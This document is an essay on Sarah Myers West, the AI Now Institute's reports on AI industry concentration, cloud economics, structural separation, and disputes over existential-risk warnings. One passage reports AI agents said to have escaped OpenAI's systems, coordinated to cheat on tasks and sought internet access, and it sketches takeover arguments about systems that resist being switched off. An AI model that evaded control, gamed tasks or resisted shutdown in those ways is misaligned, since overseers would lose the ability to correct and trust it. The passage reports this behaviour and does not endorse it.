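# Sarah Myers West on AI industry power and the limits of "safety" framing

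## Sarah Myers West, the AI Now Institute and the two reports

Sarah Myers West is a scholar of the technology industry and co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a US policy research institute that studies artificial intelligence (AI) and the power of the companies behind it. She co-wrote two of the institute's "landscape reports", which are broad surveys of the AI industry and AI policy: *Confronting Tech Power* (Kak and West, 2023) and *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and West, 2025). Both reports are based on the claim that the central problem with AI is the economic and political power of the few companies that build it. They also make two more contested claims, that warnings of human extinction tend to strengthen those companies and that governments should replace the companies' promises with enforceable rules.

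A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that a developer trains on broad data and that others adapt to many uses. Kak and West dislike the term because they think it makes such models sound like settled scientific progress. Training and running a model takes compute, meaning chips and the data centers that house them. In 2023 they cited an estimate of $20 million in computing costs to train PaLM, a Google model. West (2026) told the US Senate in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centers in the first quarter of 2026. Most AI developers rent their compute from hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

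Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. These ideas are distinct, though people often conflate them. Someone can expect AGI soon and think it harmless, or doubt that the term means anything and still worry about losing control of powerful software.

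### From online tracking to the Federal Trade Commission

Myers West earned her master's and doctoral degrees at the University of Southern California's Annenberg School. She studied the political economy of the technology industry: who owns it, how it makes money, and which laws and policies have shaped it.

*Data Capitalism* (West, 2019) traces the history of commercial tracking from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. After the dot-com bubble, technology makers needed a business model that could support online commerce, and they began using data about their users to sell advertising. Every action online came to leave a trace for some company to collect. Myers West calls the resulting system data capitalism. She argues that turning data into a commodity shifts power toward those who have access to information and can make sense of it. A shopper can do very little with the record of one purchase,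 while a company with millions of such records can sort people and predict what they will do. She adds that the system's builders justified it by pointing to the social and political benefits of online community.

Her evidence is material that technology makers, journalists and business analysts produced in those years. It is well suited to showing how a business model arose and how its makers defended it, but it cannot be used to measure how much power changed hands. In her work on AI, she again studies an asset together with the story that justifies it. The asset now includes compute as well as data, and the story is about innovation or AGI instead of online community.

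Her book *Tracing Code* (University of California Press) covers the same origins of commercial surveillance. Her Tech Policy Press biography and OECD directory entry both list it as forthcoming, and it appears not to have come out by December 2026.

In November 2021 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), brought West in as a senior advisor on AI. The FTC announced her appointment together with those of her AI Now colleagues Amba Kak and Meredith Whittaker, and all three joined an informal AI strategy group. Kak and West recall that ChatGPT came out in their last month there, which puts their departure around the end of 2022.

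The FTC enforces US law on both competition and consumer protection. It shares the job of reviewing large mergers with the Justice Department, and it can sue to block a deal that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. It also acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, such as false claims about what a product can do. Its staff therefore work mostly on particular companies and markets.

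One case shows how that work leads to questions about market structure. In 2007 Google agreed to buy DoubleClick, an advertising technology company, for $3.1 billion. The FTC heard testimony that ordinary merger law could take privacy into account, because a loss of privacy is a loss of quality for the consumer. It declined to consider this argument and allowed the deal. Google had stressed at the time that its policies barred it from combining its own data with data from other websites. It dropped that policy in 2016, when, as Kak and West note, its users had fewer places to go. Anyone who works through such cases learns to ask who owns which part of a market, what data a merger moves, and whether customers can still leave. These questions help less with dangers that would exist no matter who owned the model, and much of the disagreement over Myers West's work is about how large that class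 of dangers is.

### The AI Now Institute

The AI Now Institute was founded in 2017. It was part of New York University when Myers West worked at the institute as a research scholar, before she moved to the FTC, and it has been an independent nonprofit since mid-2022. It takes no money from corporate donors, including tech companies, and is funded by foundation grants that it describes as generally not earmarked for specific projects. This removes an obvious conflict of interest, since the institute studies how industry money shapes research. The institute is still not neutral, because it openly wants to turn AI away from its current path.

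Myers West returned from government as managing director. Press items collected by the AI Now Institute give her that title in July 2023, as do others in February 2024, when Kak was executive director. Kak appears as co-executive director in November 2024, and by February 2025 the institute's announcements call both women co-executive directors. Some directories, including the OECD's, still list Myers West as managing director.

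The institute objects to talk of extinction, but it does work on safety in the engineering sense. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, published a report in April 2025 on the national security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks.

### *Confronting Tech Power* (2023)

Kak and Myers West published their report on April 11, 2023, a little over four months after the release of ChatGPT. They meant it as strategic guidance for people who already accepted that AI was causing harm. They argued that researchers and reporters had amply documented the problems and that it was time to act.

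The report is about a hundred pages long and mostly covers US policy, in eight chapters and three shorter "spotlights". The chapters cover large AI models, the companies' data advantage, audits of algorithms, software that manages workers, antitrust, biometric surveillance, trade agreements and the US-China AI race. The spotlights cover data minimization (limits on what data a company may collect), the industry's ties to finance, and its effects on the climate. One chapter is about systems like ChatGPT. Much of the rest concerns advertising, facial recognition and workplace monitoring, so "AI" in this report refers to a far wider range of software than in most arguments about extinction.

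Kak and West propose four strategies. The first is to put the burden of proof on companies, which would have to demonstrate that they are not doing harm, as makers of food and medicine already must. Until now, journalists and outside researchers have usually had to find harmful systems after their release. Kak and West borrow the reasoning from finance. Nobody can predict which failure at a large bank will spread, the consequences can be severe, and after several crises people came to agree that banks should have to show they are following the rules. They would also prohibit some uses of AI, such as software that claims to read workers' emotions, through bright-line rules that officials can enforce without weighing each case.

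Kak and West also want regulators and advocates to coordinate across policy areas, because companies profit from the gaps between them. Their most developed example is Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to do without third-party cookies, the small files that let outside companies follow a person from site to site. Under the plan, which looked like a gain for privacy, Google could keep collecting data inside its own services, while publishers would lose much of their ability to target advertising. Publishers complained, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation, which it dropped after accepting voluntary commitments from Google. Making Google share its data more widely, the conventional competition remedy, would have spread the surveillance further. Kak and West would instead restrict data collection by every company, whatever its position in the market.

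Another strategy is to notice when industry has hollowed out a policy, and to change course. While campaigners were calling for bans on police use of facial recognition, Microsoft backed a Washington state law that required audits and consultation with stakeholders. Kak and West see the same happening to algorithmic audits in general, which the large companies now build and in some cases license to others. They credit audits by journalists and independent researchers with setting off much of the campaigning about AI, and they say that ideally such measures would accompany clear prohibitions. They object that legislators keep proposing the audits without the prohibitions.

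The last strategy is to look beyond legislation, since legislatures stall. Kak and West point to worker organizing and shareholder pressure. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, used shareholder proposals to press Microsoft to stop selling facial recognition to government bodies and to check whether its lobbying matched its stated principles.

### Existential risk in the 2023 report

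None of the eight chapters or three spotlights is about existential risk, which comes up in asides. Kak and West complain that the hype of early 2023 drew energy "toward far-off hypotheticals and away from the task at hand", and write that large language models had attracted "fear-mongering" as well as hype. A footnote there cites the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause in giant AI experiments. AGI appears in a parenthesis as a "fuzzy term" with overtones of science fiction. The chapter on large models uses the word "existential", but in reference to the concerns of a 2021 paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, such as bias and energy use, and to the question of whether anyone should build such models at all.

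So the authors knew of the early warnings and were impatient with them. Most of that year's argument came later. The best-known statement, a single sentence on the risk of extinction that the Center for AI Safety published with hundreds of signatures, appeared on May 30, seven weeks after the report. In June the journal *Nature* quoted Kak, in an item the AI Now Institute reposted, as saying that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Around the same time, Myers West said that executives like Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, were feeding the idea that AI is too difficult for Congress to grasp. She called this "a convenient narrative" that takes accountability away from the people the public has given it to.

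Both remarks are about who gains authority from a warning, and neither bears on whether the warning is true. The 2023 report offers little help in answering that question.

### *Artificial Power* (2025)

The second report appeared on June 3, 2025, with Kate Brennan of AI Now as a third author. About fifty people contributed or gave feedback. They came from unions, antitrust groups, consumer organizations and universities, and one worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

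It has four chapters. "AI's False Gods" examines the stories that make the industry's course seem inevitable, and opens with five pages on AGI, a term the earlier report had mentioned only in parentheses two years before. "Heads I Win, Tails You Lose" explains how the largest companies stand to gain from the AI market even if the boom fails. "Consulting the Record" gathers more than a decade of evidence on AI in workplaces, health care, education, government services and immigration enforcement. "A Roadmap for Action", the longest chapter at 26 pages, sets out a program for community organizers, policymakers and the public.

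Brennan and colleagues present this as a move from diagnosis to action. Kak and Myers West had announced the same move in 2023, and the bigger change was in the audience. In 2023 they thought regulators were "primed for action". In 2025 Brennan and colleagues found the political environment "more bleak than ever before", and they addressed themselves first to people already fighting corporate consolidation, economic injustice and rising authoritarianism. The AI Now Institute's later work follows from that choice. In December 2025 it launched a report on using policy to stop data center expansion, with a panel of organizers, and in September 2026 it was advertising for a researcher in local policy and land use.

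The report also made a forecast that has held up poorly. Brennan and colleagues wrote that for AI, "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon", and called the boom a bubble. When Myers West testified before the Senate Banking Committee in June 2026, she granted that AI companies' revenues were growing quickly, though at prices the companies were subsidizing. Her concern had shifted to how they pay for data centers, through large debts, some of them kept off the balance sheet, and circular deals in which AI companies invest in and buy from one another. Brennan and colleagues had tried to keep their main argument independent of the technology's success, writing in 2025 that it held whether or not AI "even works well". Myers West similarly told the senators that the harm could come whether or not the bubble burst, and especially if everything went as the industry intended.

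## The argument that a few companies control AI, and the case for separating them

In 2023 Kak and West attributed the largest technology companies' dominance in AI to three advantages: data, compute and geopolitical standing. The data advantage comes from the tracking business that Myers West had studied earlier. A company that has recorded its users' behavior for years can train and adjust its products on data that newcomers cannot buy. Kak and West also pointed out that only a handful of companies run their own computing infrastructure. AI startups rent servers from those companies and usually compete to sell themselves to one, so Kak and West called them "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". They added that the owners of infrastructure can punish their customers. Microsoft had recently threatened to restrict access to Bing search data for customers who were developing potential competitors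 to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

The geopolitical advantage comes from governments increasingly treating AI companies as strategic assets. A company facing regulation can then warn that the rules will hurt the nation. For example, Microsoft announced a very large investment in UK compute soon after the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into the cloud market. Brennan and colleagues read the investment as a hedge against enforcement. The timing fits that reading but doesn't establish the motive, since Microsoft also had ordinary commercial reasons to build data centers in Britain.

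### Why the cloud companies expect to win either way

In the 2025 report, Brennan and colleagues try to explain why startups with very good models rarely outgrow the cloud companies that host them. Developers have improved their models largely by making them bigger, and bigger models need more compute for both training and inference (answering queries). Few developers can afford their own data centers, so they sign partnerships with cloud companies, which then earn money on every answer the models produce.

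Brennan and colleagues argue that this holds whatever happens to the price of computing. If compute stays scarce, the hyperscalers control a limited supply. If models become more efficient, the hyperscalers' own costs fall and they can sell more for less. This second case relies on the Jevons paradox, the observation that total use of a resource sometimes rises when using it becomes cheaper. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek launched a model comparable to OpenAI's latest at a fraction of the compute cost. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, lost nearly 17 percent of its market value in a day, while the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose.

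The largest technology companies do not depend on selling models alone. If many good models exist and their prices fall, companies that already have customers gain the advantage. Microsoft can put AI into its office software, Google into its search page and Apple into its phones, while Amazon runs a marketplace where its cloud customers pick from many developers' models. Smaller cloud companies are a weak alternative to the largest ones. CoreWeave presented itself as an answer to the shortage of compute, but its financial documents showed that it was heavily in debt and depended almost entirely on large customers such as Microsoft.

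Brennan and colleagues think the hyperscalers are protected even if demand collapses, because others would bear part of the loss. A data center company can often walk away from a large energy contract at little risk, and the utility's other customers then pay for the power plants and lines. They say demand from data centers had already helped push household bills in Georgia up 37 percent in less than two years.

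The argument is hard to test because it predicts that the same companies will win whether compute prices fall or rise. But it depends on demand growing faster than efficiency, which the Jevons paradox describes but does not guarantee, and on the hyperscalers' biggest customers being able to pay.

### What happened between Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI is the report's main example of dependence. In its early years, Microsoft gave it computing at a fraction of the cost, and in return OpenAI promised Microsoft billions of dollars in cloud spending and a share of its revenue. By June 2025, according to Brennan and colleagues, Microsoft was entitled to 20 percent of OpenAI's revenue and to future profits of up to $92 billion. OpenAI was also spending more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's services.

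The two companies have since rewritten the deal. Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms on April 27, and the news article *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the percentage.

| | As Brennan and colleagues described it in June 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can sell | Its interface for other companies' software runs only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |
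| Revenue share | 20 percent to Microsoft | 20 percent to Microsoft through 2030, up to an undisclosed cap |
| Microsoft's rights to the technology | Access to OpenAI's intellectual property | A non-exclusive license through 2032 |
| If OpenAI reaches AGI | Its board can cut Microsoft off from the newest technology | Payments continue regardless of technical progress |

Microsoft had given up other powers a few months earlier, in late 2025. It agreed to let OpenAI become a for-profit company, a change it could have blocked, and gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). Amazon then said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

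Microsoft's income from OpenAI kept growing as its exclusive rights fell away. It totaled $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, according to company accounts cited by Prior (2026) in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. That figure includes the revenue share, so it is not directly comparable with the $1 billion in the 2025 report, but the growth is still very large. In the next quarter, the total was $10 billion, or about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*.

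Brennan and colleagues were right that such partnerships were moving from exclusivity to mutual dependence. But mutual dependence also limits the stronger party. Corden (2026) reported in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that about 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI. OpenAI got out of an exclusive contract when another giant wanted its business. It still rents from hyperscalers, but it can now make them compete with each other, so it is much less captive than it would be with a single supplier.

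### Anthropic's accounts as a test

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its finances in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. These figures are the best available check on the 2025 report's economic claims. Brennan and colleagues expected the large cloud companies to profit from AI, but described the industry as a whole as "without a clear business model or pathway to profitability".

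For Anthropic that was wrong within a year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that its revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later. In the second quarter of 2026 it made its first operating profit, $974 million. The business model is not obscure either. Kahn (2026) found in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80 percent of its revenue in the first half of the year came from business customers who pay by usage for work such as coding and accounting.

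Most of the money went into building the next models. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion in those six months on serving its customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. The existing product was therefore very profitable to run. Whether the company as a whole makes money depends on how much it chooses to spend on keeping its models among the most advanced.

Anthropic returned to an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. It blamed this mainly on computing bought under short-term contracts, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under long ones. That price difference is good evidence that the owners of compute profit from scarcity. Anthropic would have made a profit that quarter without $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' charitable donations, so the loss is poor evidence of a bubble.

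Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers are the best support for the report's claim of fragility. By November it had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is roughly thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, although some of the contracts run for many years. Anthropic must pay much of this even if its customers use little, and many of those customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, judged that its annual revenue must reach the hundreds of billions for the spending to pay off. But Anthropic had more cash at the end of June than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, so it could survive some bad quarters.

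If it did fail, its suppliers would suffer too. At least $389.9 billion of its cloud commitments are to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and a contract with a customer that cannot pay is worth little. The $6 billion that OpenAI owed Microsoft in June would likewise be worth little if OpenAI could not pay. Brennan and colleagues wrote that "the house always wins", and the hyperscalers are certainly better placed than anyone else to survive a crash, but by now they have provided a good deal of the money that AI developers are spending.

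Amazon and Google have so far gained from Anthropic's November 2026 share offering, which came to $81 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*). Amazon held 14.7 percent of the company afterward and Google held 13.7 percent, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Amazon had lent Anthropic money in 2023 and 2024 through notes that convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, whereas the public paid $83 a share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, valued the two companies' stakes at more than $300 billion, most of it paper profit.

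Yet those stakes carry little formal control, and any power Amazon and Google have over Anthropic comes mostly from what they sell it. Amazon has converted only part of its notes, and it received non-voting shares for them. Converting the rest would raise its stake to just under 24 percent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of non-voting shares as mainly "strategic business partners". The founders' company has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, and a trust with no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board.

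Anthropic itself has warned investors that its cloud suppliers, which also compete with it, might put their own computing needs first and could learn things about its business that "could inform their competitive strategies". Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported these warnings and the company's attempts to depend less on these suppliers. Anthropic's software spreads work across four makes of chip. The company has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX and has begun leasing dedicated data centers under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Even so, Google and Amazon are among the companies that may finance its infrastructure, at $20 billion and $15 billion respectively. A customer this rich can diversify, but only slowly and while still relying on some of the same suppliers.

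### Cheaper models and open weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without asking permission. A hospital or a small software company could host a free model wherever it liked, which seems to offer a way to avoid depending on a few companies.

Brennan and colleagues' argument about DeepSeek applies to much of this hope. They argued that cutting-edge advances still take vast amounts of compute, that DeepSeek's gains in reasoning also relied on scale, and that many people believed DeepSeek had "distilled" its model from one of OpenAI's, meaning it had trained its model on the stronger model's output. On this view, cheap models follow expensive ones and don't replace them. Most organizations also have to rent computing power from a cloud company to run a free model.

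That is right about the cloud companies but less so about everyone else. Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research as on serving customers, and a business that downloads a finished model pays none of that research cost. It can also move the model from one host to another, which a customer of a closed service cannot do. Open weights therefore considerably weaken the model developers' hold. They weaken the cloud companies' hold only where people can run good models on their own machines, and Apple stands to gain there because it controls the devices. Brennan and colleagues anticipated that outcome as well.

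### What separation would mean

Brennan and colleagues propose structural separation, a competition rule that bars a company from owning businesses at two levels of a supply chain. Under their plan, cloud companies could not take part in the market for foundation models, and the technology giants would have to spin off their cloud businesses as wholly independent companies. Chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Companies that make foundation models could not enter other markets related to AI. Regulators would also restrict partnerships between hyperscalers and startups, or review them before they took effect.

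The proposals would change Google the most. It designs chips, runs a cloud, develops the Gemini models and delivers them through search. It would have to give up its cloud, the cloud could not keep Gemini, and the limit on model companies might also separate Gemini from search. The proposals would also have barred Google from investing in Anthropic, to which it committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026, with $30 billion of that depending on milestones, according to Fortune (2026).

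Amazon's cloud business would become a separate company, which would have to stop making its own models. Whether it could keep reselling Claude would depend on how lawmakers defined taking part in the market. The rules would also prohibit circular deals like the one described in Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's computing over a decade, while Amazon invested $5 billion in Anthropic with an option to invest $20 billion more.

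Anthropic could keep renting chips from suppliers that no longer had a rival model to favor. But it would have to raise capital elsewhere, and not from chip designers such as Nvidia, which committed $10 billion at the share sale. A company that can raise $81 billion from the public would probably manage. Anthropic might not have managed in 2023, and the next startup might not either, because a hyperscaler is often the only investor that can offer a young developer both money and chips. The rules would also apply to Anthropic, which might have to choose between models and finished products if it sold both.

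Brennan and colleagues also propose milder rules that would not change ownership. The rules would bar a cloud provider from favoring its own products, using what it learns from hosting customers to compete with them, or punishing a customer for building a rival product. They match the dangers Anthropic described to its investors almost point for point, and they would cost less than a breakup. But they are much harder to enforce, because an outsider can seldom tell why one customer waited longer for chips than another. Google abandoned its promise to keep DoubleClick's data separate, which is a reason to prefer a rule about ownership.

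### Why existing competition law has not done this

In 2024 a federal court found that Google held illegal monopolies in search and search advertising. The Justice Department first asked the court to bar Google from investing in competing AI companies, but later revised the request. Google's stake in Anthropic went on to become one of the most valuable in the industry. Brennan and colleagues expected little from this case or from the FTC's case against Meta, however the courts ruled. They thought the Trump administration was pursuing both mainly to limit the companies' power over speech, while leaving their AI businesses unrestricted.

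Merger law has trouble with AI partnerships because its test is whether one company is acquiring another or gaining control over it. By that test no hyperscaler controls Anthropic, since the founders hold the votes. A hyperscaler also doesn't need to buy a startup that depends on it for chips. Some outright purchases go unreported, because US law requires companies to report only deals above a certain size. OpenAI's purchase of Rockset and Nvidia's purchases of Deci AI and OctoAI all fell below that threshold. In Britain, the CMA mapped the presence of five large companies across the AI supply chain, but Brennan and colleagues judge that it fell short of acting on its findings. They blame narrow legal tests and heavy lobbying.

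### Would more competition mean a faster race?

People who worry about losing control of AI may fear separating the companies more than leaving control with a few of them. Developers under pressure from rivals have less time for testing and more reason to release early. Google can pay for cautious research out of its search profits, while an independent Gemini company would have to support itself or find new investors. A government that wants to slow development would also prefer to deal with fewer companies.

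There is evidence that competitive pressure already has this effect. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators but will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

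The best reply draws on the same evidence. This race is taking place in a highly concentrated industry, and the companies in the concentrated part are paying for it. Microsoft has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon will have done the same if its plans go through. Both also earn money when the developers they back buy more computing to outdo each other. Separation would stop companies that sell chips or computing from funding the companies that need them, which could well slow the spending. But it would divide companies by layer, which would not necessarily add any new developers at the frontier.

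This reply is only partly convincing. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit before it sold any shares to the public, so the race no longer depends on hyperscalers' willingness to fund it. A spun-off Gemini would also face more market pressure than it does inside Google. Separation could make the suppliers fairer and perhaps reduce spending, but a developer independent of Amazon and Google would still have a strong incentive to release its next model before its rivals do.

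## The argument that existential-risk warnings strengthen the industry

Besides structural separation, which would change who owns AI, Brennan and colleagues want to change how people talk about it, because they think talk of AGI protects the current owners. They call AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If a machine that can do almost anything is about to arrive, building it seems more urgent than any other way of solving a problem, and nobody has to explain how it will work. Eric Schmidt, for example, dismissed the climate impact of data centers, arguing that people will not coordinate to solve climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it.

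The loose definition of AGI helps the industry. The term dates from 1997, when it distinguished a hoped-for general intelligence from "expert systems", programs that followed explicit rules in one narrow field. OpenAI and other companies revived it in the 2010s, and OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft came to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that researchers dispute even what "intelligence" and "generality" mean.

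Brennan and colleagues think that people who fear AGI also advertise it, because they describe the same all-powerful machine as the people selling it. They argue that current AI is much weaker than its makers advertise, and that talk of AGI and extinction attracts investment, feeds an arms race with China, and draws policymakers away from harms that are already happening. They also say this talk makes technologists the experts on everything, including work that nurses and teachers understand better. Only the claim about weakness bears on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, since the others could be true even if every warning were correct.

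### The case for taking extinction seriously

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Developers train AI systems instead of designing them line by line, so they cannot set a system's goals precisely or check which goals it has acquired. A system far more capable than people, with different goals, could take the resources it needed and stop anyone from switching it off. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) cited AI agents that had got out of OpenAI's systems, coordinated to cheat on tasks and sought internet access.

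Others think extinction is much less certain but still likely enough to worry about. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI pursue the aims its developers intend. In September 2026, Hubinger put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10 percent, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Hubinger gave the estimate after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, publicly resigned on September 8. Coxon said that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

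People who hold these views often deny that anyone has to choose between future and present dangers. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why we shouldn't care about both. His main point is that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On this view, calling extinction improbable is not enough reason to stop discussing it.

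*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can worsen other existential risks. A society that cannot agree on facts or trust its institutions would handle any emergency badly. If the paper is right, much of the AI Now Institute's work would also reduce existential risk.

### How capable the models are

In 2025 Brennan and colleagues supported their claim about weakness with surveys by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Eighty-four percent of respondents said that the neural networks behind large models were insufficient to achieve AGI, and 76 percent of nearly five hundred researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Brennan and colleagues also endorsed the stronger argument that AI cannot create and can only reflect,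 compress or remix what people have already made, which they credited to the linguist Emily Bender and the political scientist Henry Farrell, among others.

A 2026 result in mathematics refutes that stronger argument. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

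That proof could not have been in the training data, because it did not exist yet. If it is a remix of known techniques, so is most human mathematics, so calling it a remix does not identify a limit on machines. Some results do not fit that description at all. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about which approximations computers can find efficiently. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong author djbinder, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months.

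The survey results hold up better because they addressed a different question. A system can prove famous theorems and still fall short of people at most intellectual tasks, so the researchers may yet be right about AGI. But Brennan and colleagues used the surveys to suggest that the models were shallow, and the surveys are now badly out of date as evidence for that.

Farrell's current position is also subtler than the 2025 summary of it. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Cosma Shalizi call it a scandal that science fiction from the 1990s still shapes debate about AI. Farrell compares AI to markets and bureaucracies, which reduce a complex society to a rough summary that people can use. These summaries "both depend on and go beyond the knowledge and decisions of individual people" (quoted in Sahay, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*, 2026), which allows for results that no person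 had reached.

Critics of the industry can accept that AI is powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. For instance, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues then ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe. They also observe that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics assume superintelligence would overcome such obstacles.

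They see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A proof in Lean is among the most checkable kinds of work. When Kapoor and colleagues had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" the resulting papers. This gap is a much better reason to doubt the industry's promises than the claim that models only remix, and new evaluations can keep the evidence for it up to date. It also fits Myers West's economic argument, which does not depend on the technology failing.

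### Investment and the race with China

Brennan and colleagues describe a "Streisand effect", in which an attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. They argue that people who warn that AI could end the world convince investors and customers that it must be very powerful. OpenAI itself has written that it is hard to fathom how much human-level AI could help society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do.

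A simpler explanation for the timing, suggested by *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), is that ChatGPT caused the surge of interest and investment, and that the faster development then made more people worry about extinction. Revenue also gives investors a reason to buy, and most of Anthropic's comes from businesses that pay for work such as coding. These customers needn't believe anything about extinction. Anthropic raised a record sum two months after the warnings by Hubinger and Coxon, so the warnings clearly did not frighten investors away, but this doesn't show that they attracted any.

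The claim that existential-risk warnings strengthen the industry is more plausible for the people who work in AI than for its customers. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Connor Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism, a movement that has financed much of the work on AI risk, has grown too close to AI companies. He wants people outside the movement to lead the effort to stop the industry. So one can accept that fear of AI has helped staff and fund the companies and still think the fear is justified.

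Brennan and colleagues' own history counts against blaming extinction talk for much of the AI race with China. They report that people serving the industry's interests have invoked an AI arms race since the mid-2010s, first to oppose a federal data protection law and later to oppose antitrust bills. Long before anyone mentioned AGI, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a program of general AI research in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan. The program failed to meet its own goals. More recently, the Trump administration repealed President Biden's order on AI and pursued dominance over China harder than before.

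Brennan and colleagues have better evidence in export controls on advanced chips, which they say existential-risk arguments helped justify. But those controls closed a large market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle "deeply unhappy". The controls may help American model developers by holding back Chinese ones, which would benefit one part of the industry at the expense of another.

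People who fear extinction also disagree about China. Some want the United States to stay ahead, while others want every country to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for international cooperation to "pace" the frontier. A verified agreement to slow down seems unlikely to feed an arms race, although a company can call for such an agreement while continuing to race, as Anthropic does.

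### Whether the warnings distract people

The distraction claim is the most popular of the four and the only one that researchers have tested with large experiments. Lennard (2026) restated it in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, arguing that those who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking people to ignore data centers and AI weapons.

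Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

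| Effect of existential-risk headlines, compared with no headlines | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
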